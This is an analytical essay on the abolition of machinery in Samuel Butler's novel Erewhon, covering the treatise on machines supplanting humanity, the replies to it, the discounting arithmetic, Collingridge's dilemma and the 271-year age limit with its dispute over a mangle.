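# The abolition of machinery in Samuel Butler's Erewhon

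## The novel and its account of the abolition

Samuel Butler's *Erewhon or, Over the Range* is a satirical novel of 1872 about an English traveller who finds an unknown country behind a mountain range. The title is an anagram of "nowhere". The people of Erewhon punish illness as a crime and nurse embezzlers as if they were ill. They also live almost without machinery, although their ancestors had steam engines and railways. Some centuries before the traveller's arrival, a scholar convinced the country that machines would one day supplant the human race. The Erewhonians then destroyed every invention that had not been in use for more than 271 years and forbade all new ones. They fought a long civil war over this abolition, which is still in force when the traveller arrives.

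Butler's narrator calls the event a revolution and, elsewhere, a clean sweep. The modern word for such a step is relinquishment, which means deliberately giving up a technology, or the pursuit of it, because of what it may lead to. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, did much to popularize this sense of the word with his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in 2000. Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, largely because their products might copy themselves. He proposed that people refrain from developing the most dangerous technologies and limit the search for some of the knowledge behind them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred a narrower version, "fine-grained relinquishment", in which researchers continue to work in a field but forgo particular capabilities, such as devices that can replicate unaided in the natural environment.

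Joy and Kurzweil wrote more than a century after Butler, so the label applies to Erewhon only in retrospect. The Erewhonians acted on a fear of what machines would become, which fits the label well enough. Their method fits it less well, because they destroyed equipment they used every day, while Joy and Kurzweil were mostly discussing things that nobody had built yet.

### The plot and the making of the book

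The narrator is unnamed in the 1872 novel but is called Higgs in the sequel, *Erewhon Revisited* (1901). He goes to a colony to work on a sheep station and crosses the ranges hoping to find land and money. The Erewhonians imprison him, teach him their language, and send him to the capital, where he lodges with a rich merchant, Mr Nosnibor. He falls in love with Nosnibor's younger daughter, Arowhena, and visits the Colleges of Unreason, the country's university. When he hears that the authorities mean to prosecute him, he escapes with Arowhena in a balloon. Back in England, he publishes his adventures to raise money for a company that will ship Erewhonians to Queensland, where they will work for sugar planters and be converted to Christianity.

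Butler had farmed sheep in New Zealand, and *Erewhon (1872)*, by St John's College, Cambridge, traces the novel's setting to his explorations there. While still in the colony, he wrote "Darwin among the Machines", an article that the *Press* of Christchurch printed in June 1863 under the name Cellarius. In his *Preface to the Revised Edition* of 1901, he described it as the first part of *Erewhon* that he wrote. He reworked it for a London paper, the *Reasoner*, in 1865 and again for the novel, where it became the Book of the Machines, the treatise that persuades the Erewhonians to abolish their machinery.

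Butler wrote a second article for the *Press* that considered machines from a different point of view, and he later based a few pages of the novel on it. A note in the Project Gutenberg text places those pages in chapter XXIII, but the page numbers in the Shrewsbury edition of *Erewhon or, Over the Range* (1923) place them at the end of chapter XXV, where a second Erewhonian writer answers the treatise. Butler had therefore tried out both sides of the argument in newspapers before he wrote the novel.

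In 1870 a friend suggested that Butler string his articles together. He worked on the manuscript on Sundays. Chapman & Hall rejected it in 1871, and Trübner published the first edition of *Erewhon, or, Over the range* anonymously at the end of March 1872. It sold out in about three weeks. In a new preface that June, Butler rejected some reviewers' assumption that the chapters on machines ridiculed Darwin. He also admitted that the book had a fair number of inconsistencies, but blamed them chiefly on the Erewhonians, who were "really a very difficult people to understand."

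Butler wrote more frankly in 1901 that *Erewhon* had no central idea and hardly any story, and was not an organic whole. This matters to anyone who treats the abolition as a policy, because he assembled the book from pieces written at different times. Where two details conflict, he most likely never checked one against the other.

When Butler revised *Erewhon, or, Over the Range* in 1901, his copyright was running out and he needed substantial new material to renew it. He added about sixty pages, though he would rather have cut forty or fifty. The additions include two new chapters, XXVI and XXVII, on the rights of animals and of vegetables. Judging by the pagination of the Shrewsbury edition, these chapters make up less than half of the sixty pages, so most of the new writing must be elsewhere in the book. Butler said he had tried to match it to the old so well that only the best critics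 would find the joins.

The machine chapters were certainly in the 1872 text, because reviewers were arguing about them within weeks of publication. Some sentences about the abolition may have been added later, and the 1981 edition of *Erewhon or, Over the range* by Hans-Peter Breuer and Daniel Howard is the natural place to check.

### How the story of the abolition comes out

Butler reveals the abolition gradually. In chapter VII a magistrate searches the narrator, finds his watch, and marches him with obvious hatred to a museum full of broken machinery. Neither man speaks the other's language, so the narrator can see that the magistrate is angry but can't learn why.

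Alone in his cell in chapter VIII, the narrator tries to explain the wrecked machinery he has seen. The Erewhonians strike him as about as advanced as Europeans of the twelfth or thirteenth century. Yet they recognized a watch, and they have carefully preserved and labelled the wreckage, so he reasons that their ancestors must have had the latest Victorian inventions. He concludes that the country used up its coal and iron. The guess is sensible, but he adds at once that he later found it entirely mistaken. It does not occur to him that a country might have given up its engines on purpose. His language teacher tries to explain why the watch is so serious an offence, but the narrator doesn't yet know enough Erewhonian to follow.

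The first real account of the abolition comes in chapter IX, on the road to the capital. The narrator travels blindfolded by day and receives visitors at his inn in the evening, among them graduates of the Colleges of Unreason, where their main subject was hypothetics, the study of impossible contingencies. They tell him that a professor of hypothetics wrote a book proving that machines would supplant mankind, and that he won the country over. They also describe the 271-year limit and the ban on invention, under which inventors are legally considered to have typhus. Their account takes up about a paragraph. Near the end of the journey the blindfold comes off and he sees some of the evidence himself. The raised road into the city was once a railway, and the ruins of a station stand near Nosnibor's garden.

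The history proper begins in chapter XXII, when the narrator meets an antiquary in the university city. The antiquary, the most learned man in Erewhon on old machinery, has heard about the watch and wants to see its owner. The narrator now learns of the war between the machinists, who wanted to keep the machines, and the anti-machinists, who won. The antiquary gives him a reprint of the professor's treatise. Chapters XXIII to XXV contain the narrator's English version of it, followed by extracts from the one serious reply. He reports the outcome only in the closing lines of chapter XXV, where he declines to describe the civil wars because they lie beyond his scope.

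Butler spends most of three chapters on the argument for destroying the machines, but only a page or two in total on what happened when people destroyed them.

### One timeline and two dates

Put in order, the scattered passages give this sequence:

| Stage | What happens | When | Chapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatise | The professor publishes the Book of the Machines; one writer makes a serious reply | About 400 or some 500 years before the visit | IX, XXII, XXV |
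| Wrangling | The parties argue over how far back the destruction should reach and settle on 271 years | "Several years" | XXV |
| Destruction and ban | The Erewhonians get rid of the younger machines and forbid new inventions | After the settlement | IX, XXII, XXV |
| Reaction and civil war | The machinists come close to winning; the anti-machinists crush them | "Many years" | XXII, XXV |
| Cooling | Passion over the machines dies away | Complete some 200 years before the visit | XXII |
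| Antiquarian revival | Scholars search for fragments and write treatises on their uses | From then on | XXII |
| Visit | The narrator arrives with a watch | About 1870 | I, VII, XXIX |

The order of the third and fourth stages is less clear than it appears in the table. In chapter XXV the Erewhonians destroy the inventions, and "then" come the reactionary civil wars. In chapter XXII "the victors" wreck the complicated machines and burn the engineers' workshops, which suggests that the destruction came after the war. The two accounts can both be true if a first round of destruction provoked the war and the winners completed it afterwards, but this is an inference that Butler never states explicitly.

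The novel contradicts itself more plainly about the date. The graduates in chapter IX put the professor's book "about four hundred years" before the narrator's visit, while chapter XXII puts the revolution "some five hundred years" before it. Counted back from 1870, these dates are roughly 1470 and 1370. Either way, the Erewhonians scrapped their railways while Europe was still medieval.

The length of the quarrel also depends on which date is used for the revolution. In Chapter XXII, tempers cooled about two hundred years before the visit. War and resentment together therefore lasted around three hundred years if the revolution took place five centuries before the visit, or about two hundred if it took place four centuries before.

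The later chapter probably deserves more weight than chapter IX. By then the narrator speaks the language fluently, has met a specialist, and says that he is giving the particulars, whereas chapter IX reports conversation at an inn. But both figures are round numbers, and Butler kept both when he revised the book in 1901.

Butler may have been more careful about dates in private. Henry Festing Jones, his friend and biographer, says in his introduction to the Shrewsbury edition that he found a chronology for each of the two Erewhon novels among the papers of R. A. Streatfeild, Butler's literary executor. Jones gave both to the British Museum and printed a facsimile of the one for *Erewhon* in the 1923 volume, with a caption describing it as a list of the dates of events in the stories. But the list is a working paper, not part of the novel, which gives the two round numbers and no way to decide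 between them.

### How far to trust the narrator

Nearly everything about the abolition comes from the narrator, who is unreliable. In chapter XXIX he lets the Italian captain who rescues him believe that he is an English lord and Arowhena a Russian countess. He presents her to the captain of the next ship as a Peruvian lady. He then remarks that the memory of so many falsehoods would make him miserable without his religion to console him.

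The narrator also has a financial reason to make Erewhon look defenceless. His book doubles as a prospectus for the Queensland company, and he assures investors that the Erewhonians have no gunpowder, so his party could capture as many of them as it liked if they resisted.

The narrator's informants are also questionable sources. Shortly before the antiquary appears in chapter XXII, the narrator warns that he was rarely sure what the men he met in the university city really meant. The scholars there dread committing themselves and will often argue for what they know to be untrue. His host in the city, Mr Thims, introduces him to the antiquary. The anti-machinists left no trace of opposition when they won, so later histories of the war probably come from the winning side, though the reply to the professor did survive. The narrator reports the most striking statistic, that the war halved the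 population, as hearsay.

Some parts of the story are better supported. The narrator himself saw the broken engines, the old railway line and the ruined station. The limit of 271 years appears in chapters IX and XXV, and the civil war in chapters XXII and XXV. It seems reasonable to rely on these details and to be more cautious about anything he mentions only once, in passing and secondhand.

The narrator mocks his hosts throughout, and in chapter IX he adds "or unreasoning" when he mentions the professor's reasoning. His bluntest verdict, that the Erewhonians "cut their throats in the matter of machinery", comes at the start of chapter XXVI. That is one of the two chapters added in 1901, so the verdict may well be an afterthought from some thirty years after the novel first appeared. The narrator's contempt is also not simply Butler's, because the narrator is himself a target of the satire: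 he plans to carry people off to the plantations and counts it as missionary work.

The treatise needs the most caution, because it is the longest piece of evidence and the one the narrator has handled most freely. He had learned Erewhonian from a prison tutor and the jailer's daughter. He wrote his English version in a hurry during his last weeks in the capital, and he calls it a résumé in one sentence and a translation two sentences later. He omits part of the argument four times, usually saying it is too obscure. He had to throw the original out of the balloon to stay above the sea, so nobody in England can check his version against it.

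He also admits that he does not know the technical terms and has sometimes replaced Erewhonian names and ideas with English ones. The graduates in chapter IX claim that the old mechanical knowledge was far beyond that of Victorian England, yet the professor writes about steam engines, railways, watches and calculating machines, which an English reader of 1872 would have recognised. The substitutions may explain this discrepancy, or Butler may just have described the machines he knew.

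The longest of the four gaps is in chapter XXV, where the narrator omits a passage that he estimates was far longer than everything he translated. In it the professor sorted machines into genera and species, traced the links between them, and pointed to useless parts that had survived from earlier designs. The translation therefore lacks most of the professor's detailed evidence that machines evolve.

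## The argument for destroying machines while they are harmless

What the narrator did translate is enough to show why the professor wanted to destroy the machines. The reasons come in no particular order in chapters XXIII to XXV, among long comparisons of engines with molluscs, potatoes and bees. Arranged as an argument, they run:

1. No existing machine is dangerous (XXIII).
2. Machines improve faster than any living thing ever has (XXIII, XXIV).
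3. If they keep improving, they may become conscious and supplant humanity (XXIII to XXV).
4. People depend on machines more each year (XXIV, XXV).
5. Giving machines up therefore costs more the longer people wait (inferred from XXIV and XXV).
6. People should therefore destroy the more advanced machines now and stop all further progress, even at the price of "infinite suffering" (XXIII to XXV).

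The professor never says outright that withdrawal gets harder every year, though he comes close when he discusses steam. The rest of the list follows his wording fairly closely.

He insists in the first chapter of *The Book of the Machines* that he doesn't fear any existing machine, and he repeats this a page later. He thinks present machines are to future ones as the early reptiles are to man. This makes him hard to refute, because showing that steam engines are harmless doesn't answer his argument. But he also can't point to any injury that machines have caused, so his case rests entirely on his forecast.

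He begins his forecast with the speed at which machines have developed. He asks readers to assume that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years, and then to consider how far machines have come in the last thousand. At the end of chapter XXIV he calls this speed "the most alarming feature in the case" and apologises for mentioning it so often. In one of his examples, a plough runs on whatever the ploughman or his horse has eaten, while a steam engine burns its own fuel. Steam engines have also acquired governors, which regulate their speed, and devices that keep them oiled.

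All this is true, but machines improve faster than the mollusc did because engineers plan the improvements, while the mollusc evolved by natural selection. That difference in speed doesn't show where the improvements will end.

The professor also argues that machines may one day become conscious, since consciousness once arose on a planet that had none. He thinks people and machines differ mainly in degree, so enough successive improvements could produce something superior to humanity.

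To show how far people depend on machines, he lists the stokers, colliers, coal merchants, train drivers and sailors who spend their lives keeping engines fuelled. He suspects that more people now tend machines than tend other people. Nobody can easily stop, because anyone who fails to encourage better machinery falls behind his competitors and may be ruined. In chapter XXV he adds that steam has let the population grow, so suddenly taking it away wouldn't return people to their earlier way of life. It would be as though the population had doubled overnight with no extra food, and he expects "a general break-up and time of anarchy". He laments that people have already been blind for so long. If the population keeps growing with the machinery, each generation that waits will have more people to feed when it gives the machinery up.

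Butler may not have believed any of this. In a letter to Charles Darwin of 11 May 1872, he called the theory that machines would supplant the human race "obviously absurd". He said he had first developed it for fun, then put it in the novel to show how easily an ingenious writer can make an absurd proposition plausible. His real target was Joseph Butler's *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), which defends Christianity by comparing it with the course of nature. The letter is an apology to a man he admired, so he had good reason to play the theory down. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a book chapter on early ideas about self-reproducing machines, commentators still disagree about whether he meant to support Darwin's theory or criticise it. Butler disowned only the forecast, however. He did not mention the points on dependence and population to Darwin, and a reader can accept those without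 expecting machines to become conscious.

### Why he wanted destruction as well as a halt

The professor wants to stop the invention of new machines, and in chapter XXIII he asks rhetorically whether it isn't also necessary "for this end" to destroy the more advanced machines. He gives no reason at that point. Destroying any machine is odd if no existing one is dangerous, since the obvious policy would be to keep the existing machines and stop inventing more.

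In chapter XXIV, the Erewhonian writer treats dependence on machines as a kind of servitude that has already begun. He therefore argues that people should destroy as many machines as they can spare, lest the machines "tyrannise over us even more completely". Halting progress would not end this servitude, since stokers would still have to shovel coal for the existing machines.

He also sees that destroying machines would be useless if people kept replacing them. People constantly scrap machines to install better ones, and in his telling the machines do not object and even reward people for it. He recommends destroying machines without replacing them because he says this is what they resent.

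By his own account of how machines improve, halting their development without destroying any would have removed the danger he fears most. He says in chapter XXIV that machines can't struggle for existence by themselves, so people do it for them by keeping good designs and discarding bad ones. Machines also reproduce only with human help, as red clover reproduces only with the help of the humble-bee. If people stopped helping, the machines of his day, which he has already called harmless, would stay as they were. A halt would have deprived the country of future improvements without starving anyone.

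So the case for destruction depends on the claim that a halt to improving machines would fail. This is a reasonable worry, because a manufacturer who secretly improved his looms would undersell his honest competitors, and the existing workshops would make the improvements easy. If Erewhon had to start again from much older machinery, cheating would take longer to become dangerous. This is probably the best argument available to the professor, though he doesn't put it this way in the pages that the narrator translated.

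The professor wanted to destroy the improvements of the last three hundred years. If the Erewhonians took another three hundred years to recover them, they would delay the danger by three hundred years. His opponents place that danger ten thousand or a hundred thousand years away, so the wait would be at most 3% longer, and possibly only 0.3%, which is a small gain for infinite suffering.

Destruction may also make a halt on new machines easier to maintain. A country with no railways has no railway companies asking permission to build a slightly better engine, and it has fewer engineers who know how to build one. This seems a stronger reason for destroying machines than the delay it would cause. But the argument requires evidence that a halt would fail without the destruction and hold with it, and "The Book of the Machines" doesn't try to provide any.

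### Every machine, or only some of them

Butler had made a much more drastic recommendation in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter he published under a pen name in the *Press* in 1863. He wrote that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed" against machines, that anyone who wished the human species well should destroy every one of them, and that humanity should return to its primeval condition. Earlier in the letter he had traced all machinery back to the lever, so taken literally, his proposal would cover even simple tools such as the crowbar.

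He then anticipated the objection that this was impossible. If so, he replied, the mischief is already done, and people are slaves who have accepted their slavery. The reply is neat, but it allows only two possibilities, that people destroy every machine or that they have already lost.

The professor accepts the same objection. In chapter XXIV he imagines that all machines vanish at once, including knives, levers and clothes, along with all machine-made food and all knowledge of mechanical laws. He thinks humanity would be extinct in six weeks. A few people might linger, but within a year or two they would be worse off than monkeys. "Man's very soul is due to the machines," he writes, and he concludes that destroying all of them is out of the question.

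In his 1863 letter, Butler used the impossibility of total abolition as proof that people were already enslaved. The professor takes it as a reason to destroy only the machines people can do without, and at the end of the treatise he is content to "trust ourselves to deal with those that remain." This policy is far more practical, but it requires someone to decide which machines are dispensable, a difficulty the letter avoided. In chapter XXIII, the professor has already said that a machine is only a device and asked who can draw any line.

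The professor is also less certain than the writer of the letter, who thought the supremacy of the machines was "simply a question of time" and that no truly philosophic mind could doubt it. The professor claims only that machines resemble living things enough to make people "seriously uneasy about the future". His remedy ought therefore to be less drastic, and it is, though only compared with the letter's call to go back to the primeval condition of the race.

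### The case for letting it happen

In chapter XXV the professor presents his opponents' view fairly and at length. They accept his forecast that humanity may one day be to the machines what the horse and the dog are to humanity, but they don't mind.

The objectors first say that the change won't come in their own time, nor in ten thousand years, "or ten times that", and they ask whether it is wise to worry about anything so remote. The professor never disputes the date, and he himself speaks of what machines may become in twenty thousand or a hundred thousand years.

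They also expect the change to be so gradual that nobody will notice it. The interests of people and machines will never clash sharply enough to cause a battle, and custom will keep people from ever feeling that their dignity has been offended.

Above all, opponents of destroying the machines expect to be comfortable. The machines will need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce, so it will be in their interest to treat people well. Most people will accept any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing at a lower price. The opponents say it would be foolish to refuse these benefits merely because the machines gain even more.

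Much of this comes from the 1863 letter, some of it nearly word for word, including the claim that people will be better off under "the beneficent rule of the machines". But in the letter Butler both predicted this kind treatment and demanded war to the death, and he gave hardly any reason for moving from one to the other. In the novel, he gave the prediction to the professor's opponents and the call for war to the professor, who therefore needed a reason to fight.

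One weakness of the opponents' argument is that it depends on people remaining useful to the machines. The opponents compare people with domestic animals and say that the human habit of eating meat has made those animals happier on the whole, which is debatable. They promise that the machines "will not eat us", but they say there is no cause for anxiety "so long as" people are profitable to the machines. In 1863 Butler had noted that machines would depend on people until the machines' reproductive organs were much further developed, and the professor argues in chapter XXIV that such a development may come. A good reply to the opponents is therefore that machines will have no reason to be kind once they can reproduce without help.

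The professor says he has "nothing in common" with people who would accept being surpassed by machines. He shrinks with horror from believing that his race can ever be surpassed, just as he would from believing that his ancestors were anything other than human. If he thought that even one of them had been another kind of being, a million years ago, he would lose all self-respect and take no further interest in life. He feels the same about his descendants.

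The professor is appealing to pride. He calls a future under the machines "dishonourable", but he doesn't claim that people would suffer in it or deny that they might be happier. Earlier he complains that machines have exploited a grovelling preference for material over spiritual interests. A person can reasonably care about such things, just as someone might refuse to live as a pet however good the food was. But the professor would impose infinite suffering on other people for the sake of this feeling. His only justification is his belief that nearly everyone shares it, although he has just said that many people seem inclined to acquiesce in such a future.

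The feeling also rests on a denial of human evolution, which his own argument relies on. In chapter XXIV he tells readers always to remember that chances and changes over "many millions of years" moulded the human body into its present shape. In chapter XXIII, assuming the theory of evolution, he says that humanity descended from things with no consciousness at all, and argues from this that conscious machines could descend from unconscious ones. If he denies that descent, he loses one of his main reasons for thinking that machines could become more than machines, but by his own account he should already have lost his self-respect if he accepts it.

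The contradiction weakens the case for the policy less than it may appear to. The professor could have accepted that his ancestors were apes and still objected to being replaced, because people can influence their descendants even though they didn't choose their ancestors. He chose to link the two questions, but if they are separate, he needs another reason to count the rise of the machines as a loss, and the treatise doesn't contain one.

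### Abolition as amputation

The one writer who seriously replies to the treatise rejects the idea that machines are a rival race. In chapter XXV he calls a machine an extra-corporeal limb, meaning a part of the human body that lies outside it. In his account, a spade lengthens the forearm, a pocket-book holds a man's memory, and a train is a "seven-leagued foot" that five hundred people may own at once.

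If machines are limbs, as the reply argues, then abolishing them would be amputation. The reply doesn't use that word, at least in the extracts the narrator gives, but the conclusion follows directly. There would be no masters to rebel against, and the Erewhonians who break up a railway would be cutting off their own feet, and healthy ones, since the professor admits that the machines are harmless.

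His own evidence fits this view rather well. He says that people would die without machines, that machines made them what they are, and that the air they breathe is hardly more necessary to their animal life than machinery is to their civilisation. But nobody thinks of himself as a slave to the air. Dependence looks like bondage only if someone on the other side benefits from it, and the two writers' disagreement is over whether any such beneficiary exists or ever will.

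Butler had tried out this reply in the *Press* article *Lucubratio Ebria* of July 1865. There he called it a mistake to treat machines as separate beings and expect their final triumph, a view he attributed to "a previous correspondent of this paper", who was Butler himself. The article also contains an objection to the other half of the professor's policy, the ban on new machines. Butler argued that people advance mainly by adding new limbs, and that a civilisation which stops inventing them becomes as fixed as that of the ants. His example was the Chinese, which reflects a common Victorian prejudice and is weak evidence, but the objection doesn't depend on it. If machines are limbs, destroying the existing ones would maim people, and banning new ones would also stunt their development.

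The professor might answer that surgeons sometimes remove a limb before it kills the patient. But they usually have some sign of disease, while he has only a forecast. Neither side can settle the matter without a way to compare the certain loss of the limb with an uncertain loss far in the future.

### What it costs to wait

The professor gives no figures, so the numbers here are invented to show how his argument works. Suppose that giving up the machines today would cause Erewhon 10 units of suffering, and that this amount rises by 2% a year as people grow more dependent on them. Suppose also that if people keep the machines, there is a 10% chance that the machines will supplant them in 10,000 years, a loss of 10,000 units. The expected harm, which is the loss multiplied by its probability, is then 1,000 units. For simplicity, assume that giving up the machines at any time before then removes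 the danger completely.

| Year of withdrawal (invented figures) | Cost when it happens | Same cost valued today, discounted at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 | 10 |
| In 100 years | 72 | 3.8 |
| In 200 years | 525 | 1.4 |
| In 250 years | 1,413 | 0.9 |

If a unit of suffering counts the same whenever it happens, the professor is right. Withdrawal today would cause 10 units of suffering and avoid an expected 1,000, and it will cause more the longer it is delayed. After about 233 years it would cause more than 1,000 units and no longer be worthwhile. The strongest argument for acting early is that this opportunity closes more than 9,700 years before the harm arrives, while the machines are still harmless.

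The answer reverses if we discount the future, which means counting a later loss for less than the same loss now, by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 3% a year, an expected loss of 1,000 units in 10,000 years counts today for a fraction of a unit with more than a hundred zeros after the decimal point. Even a tiny discount rate defeats the professor's argument. With these figures, acting now is worth a loss of 10 units only if the rate is below about 0.046% a year. As the last column of the table shows, leaving the job to the next generation looks better to every generation, because the discount rate is higher than the rate at which the loss from destroying the machines grows.

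When the professor's opponents ask why anyone should worry about something so remote, they are in effect giving less weight to harm because it is far in the future. He refuses to do this, since he feels the same horror about his descendants however distant they are. One reason to agree with him is that pain is just as painful when it happens later. But people in the distant future may be better equipped to deal with the problem, or may not exist at all, and it would be strange to ignore this when deciding how much to suffer on their behalf.

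The example also assumes that being supplanted is a loss. The opponents would count it as zero, or even as a gain, so withdrawal wouldn't be worth 10 units at any discount rate. This is why the professor's argument depends on his pride. He can't mean "infinite suffering" literally, because preventing a finite harm would not justify it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The 10% is the least reliable number in the example. If the chance of being supplanted were 0.1%, the expected harm would be 10 units and acting now would only break even. If the chance were lower still, the Erewhonians could expect to do themselves more harm by acting now than they would prevent. A reader can't tell from the professor's comparisons with reptiles and clover which of these chances is right.

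David Collingridge, who studied how societies make decisions about technology, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can control a technology but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the problems with air pollution or leaded petrol. By the time those problems were obvious, cars were in wide use.

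Collingridge called this hardening entrenchment and attributed it to technologies coming to depend on one another, so that changing one means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, adds a political cause. People and institutions adjust their behaviour to a technology, and groups with an interest in keeping it form and obstruct control. The professor's corresponding examples are coal merchants and a population that has grown because of steam.

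The invented figures show when waiting for better evidence is the better choice. Suppose the Erewhonians wait until they know for certain whether the machines will supplant them, and give up the machines only if the answer is yes, which has a 10% chance. If the answer comes in 100 years, their expected loss is 10% of 72 units, or about 7, which is less than the 10 they would lose by giving up the machines now. If it takes 250 years, the expected loss is about 141. Without discounting, waiting is better only if the answer comes within about 116 years, and it's hard to see why it would come that soon if the danger is ten thousand years away.

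Erewhon is in a worse position than the motorists of 1908, who didn't know the harm cars would do but could still have changed course easily. When the professor writes, the harm from machines is just as unknown, and steam is already entrenched, so his country has the disadvantages of acting both early and late. The people who first saw a steam engine could have stopped most easily, but they had even less reason to be afraid.

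Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct, which he called corrigible, because he didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem. If such a decision is wrong, people can find out quickly and undo the damage, both at little expense. Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that nobody can tell how much to spend on it without some idea of how likely and how severe the mistakes will be. He thinks people can usually predict something, and should rely more on their predictions as they gain experience.

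The professor would agree with Croy that prediction is possible. In chapter XXV he argues that the future follows from the present as surely as fire follows from a light applied to dry shavings. But he says people feel sure of this when they know the circumstances fully and have seen what came of them before. Nobody in Erewhon has seen a race of machines supplant its makers, so by his own standard he has no grounds for confidence.

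His policy also does badly by Collingridge's standard. If the Erewhonians destroy the machines and are never supplanted, they will never know whether the destruction saved them or there was no danger in the first place. A mistake would therefore be almost impossible to discover, and discovering it would not bring back the people who starved. Keeping the machines isn't easy to correct either, since reversing that decision gets harder every year.

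Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge also proposed other remedies, which later writers have tended to neglect. These included keeping several technical options open and directly managing how entrenched a technology becomes. In Erewhon this might have meant maintaining enough horses, carts and canals to survive without railways, and not letting the food supply depend on steam. This would have been expensive, but it would have kept machines easier to give up while people learned more about the danger. Neither the professor nor the writer who replied to him considers it.

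## How the limit of 271 years was chosen

At the end of the treatise, in chapter XXV, the professor asks the country to destroy every improvement of the last three hundred years. He would prefer to go back another two hundred and accepts three hundred as a compromise, but he warns that anything less "will be insufficient."

After several years of wrangling, all parties in Erewhon agreed on 271 years, 29 fewer than the professor's minimum and not much more than half of what he wanted. The graduates in chapter IX say the figure was reached through a series of compromises. Chapter XXV mentions only one dispute, over a kind of mangle that washerwomen used a great deal. The mangle was finally ruled dangerous, though Butler doesn't say by whom. It had been invented just within the 271 years, so it was abolished.

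The professor lost by his own standard, since 271 years is 29 short of the 300 he said he would settle for. He also negotiated poorly, because he announced what he wanted and what he would settle for in the same sentence, so his opponents could start bargaining at 300. But it's hard to say how much the missing 29 years mattered. He never explains why 300 years would be enough and 299 would not. On his opponents' dates, another 29 years of lost progress would postpone the danger by 0.3% at most.

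### The mangle

The box mangle was a machine for pressing linen smooth. It is older than the kind of mangle many people now think of, a pair of rollers for squeezing water out of wet clothes. The Museum of English Rural Life (MERL) has a box mangle with an oak frame more than two metres long. The user wound the washing around loose wooden rollers and laid them on a flat bed, underneath a large box full of rubble. She then turned a crank to run the box back and forth over the rollers, and its weight flattened the cloth. Museum Wales' *Box mangle* describes a similar machine from Cowbridge, with stones in the box and a chain to pull it.

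Mansell, in *The Mangle House*, quotes an engineering encyclopaedia of 1838 that calls the mangle a very useful substitute for heated irons but the labour excessive, because the user had to keep stopping the heavy box and sending it back. The London firm of Baker solved this with a gear that reversed the box while the handle kept turning in one direction. Upright mangles, which took up less floor space, were in use by the 1820s. Butler doesn't say which kind the Erewhonians quarrelled over.

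A hand-cranked mangle is much less alarming than the steam engines that worried the professor, because it runs on the washerwoman's muscle power, can't regulate itself, and plays no part in making other machines. Mangles did hurt people, though. *Death by Mangle* (Gillott, 2011) cites an 1866 factory inspection report about a worker who caught an arm in the cog wheels while cleaning a mangle and died eight hours later. Such accidents are a reason to put a guard over the cogs, but the treatise is not concerned with that kind of danger.

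The people with most to lose from a ban on mangles were poor. Mansell describes "mangle women" who kept a machine in the largest room of the cottage and pressed their neighbours' washing for a penny or two. Gillott finds the same trade in Victorian fiction. In George Eliot's "Janet's Repentance", Sally Butts loses her livelihood when she has to sell her mangle. In Dickens's *Our Mutual Friend*, Betty Higden has a mangle in her cottage and is determined not to die in the workhouse.

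Gillott concludes that Butler was commenting on the New Poor Law of 1834, which forced the destitute into workhouses. The novel offers some support for this. In chapter IX, the narrator's language teacher tells him that he could have been severely punished for being poor, so an Erewhonian washerwoman who lost her income might also become a criminal. Gillott also thinks the loss of the mangle has a eugenic meaning, because people of "inferior physique" would lose their living. This is much less convincing, because the worry about inferior physique in chapter XXV comes from the writer who defended the machines, and he doesn't connect it with mangles.

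The parties spent years arguing over a mangle rather than the railways, probably because they were negotiating an age limit. Only machines close in age to the proposed limits were then worth arguing about. Lowering the limit from 300 years to 250 could not save the steam engine if it was much younger than either. The mangle was about 271 years old, so changing the limit by a single year could decide whether it was kept.

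The result also looks like a trade. The professor's supporters got the mangle banned, and their opponents kept everything invented in the 29 years before the limit. Butler never says what those inventions were. If this is how it happened, the Erewhonians judged one machine on its merits, and badly, then used its age to decide what happened to all the others.

### What a limit by age can and can't do

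An age limit has the advantage of being easy to state. A factory owner can't ask for an exception on the grounds that his looms are harmless, because the only test is age. Examining every kind of machine separately would have taken the Erewhonians far too long if each had taken as long as the mangle. The limit is also hard to reopen, since saving one more machine would mean moving the date for everything else of the same age.

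The disadvantage of the limit is that it sorts machines by when they appeared, while the treatise is about what they may turn into. For example, people would have to destroy a new corkscrew but could keep an old cannon.

The best defence of the limit is that age is a rough proxy for something more important but harder to measure, such as complexity. The professor's target was the more advanced machines, and later machines do tend to be more advanced because engineers build on earlier ones. But age is a poor guide to the complexity of the mangle, which is a box of stones on rollers. Clockwork is far more intricate, though in Europe it is centuries older.

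The professor wanted to spare the machines that people can't do without, and age might also be a guide to which those are. Knives, levers and clothes are all ancient, so an age limit protects the barest necessities. But it doesn't protect steam power, which is recent and, by his own account, just as hard to give up suddenly. England had about four million people in 1601 and more than twenty million in 1871. Many of the extra people relied on machines and methods less than 271 years old.

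A machine's age is a fair guide to how complex it is, but not to how much people depend on it. Under the limit, people destroy steam engines, which are complicated, even though they need them.

The wording of chapter IX, where the Erewhonians keep machinery that has been "in use" for more than 271 years, suggests another possible defence of the limit. A machine that people have used for that long without being supplanted by it has a good record. But the professor admits that every machine in Erewhon had a good record. He fears their descendants, and an old machine can have dangerous descendants just as a new one can.

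Even the age of a machine is hard to establish. The treatise refers to "improvements", chapter XXV to inventions "discovered", and chapter IX to machinery "in use", and these could give three different dates for the same device. Scandinavians, for example, were smoothing linen with a board and a roller by 1444. John Florio's Italian-English dictionary of 1598 describes a mangle as a press for giving cloth a gloss. MERL dates the invention of the box mangle to the seventeenth century, but only as hearsay. In 1872 the mangle was therefore 428 years old, or 274, or perhaps 200, depending on which of these devices counts as the same invention. A limit that is exact to the year requires exact invention dates, which household equipment doesn't have.

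### "Who can draw any line?"

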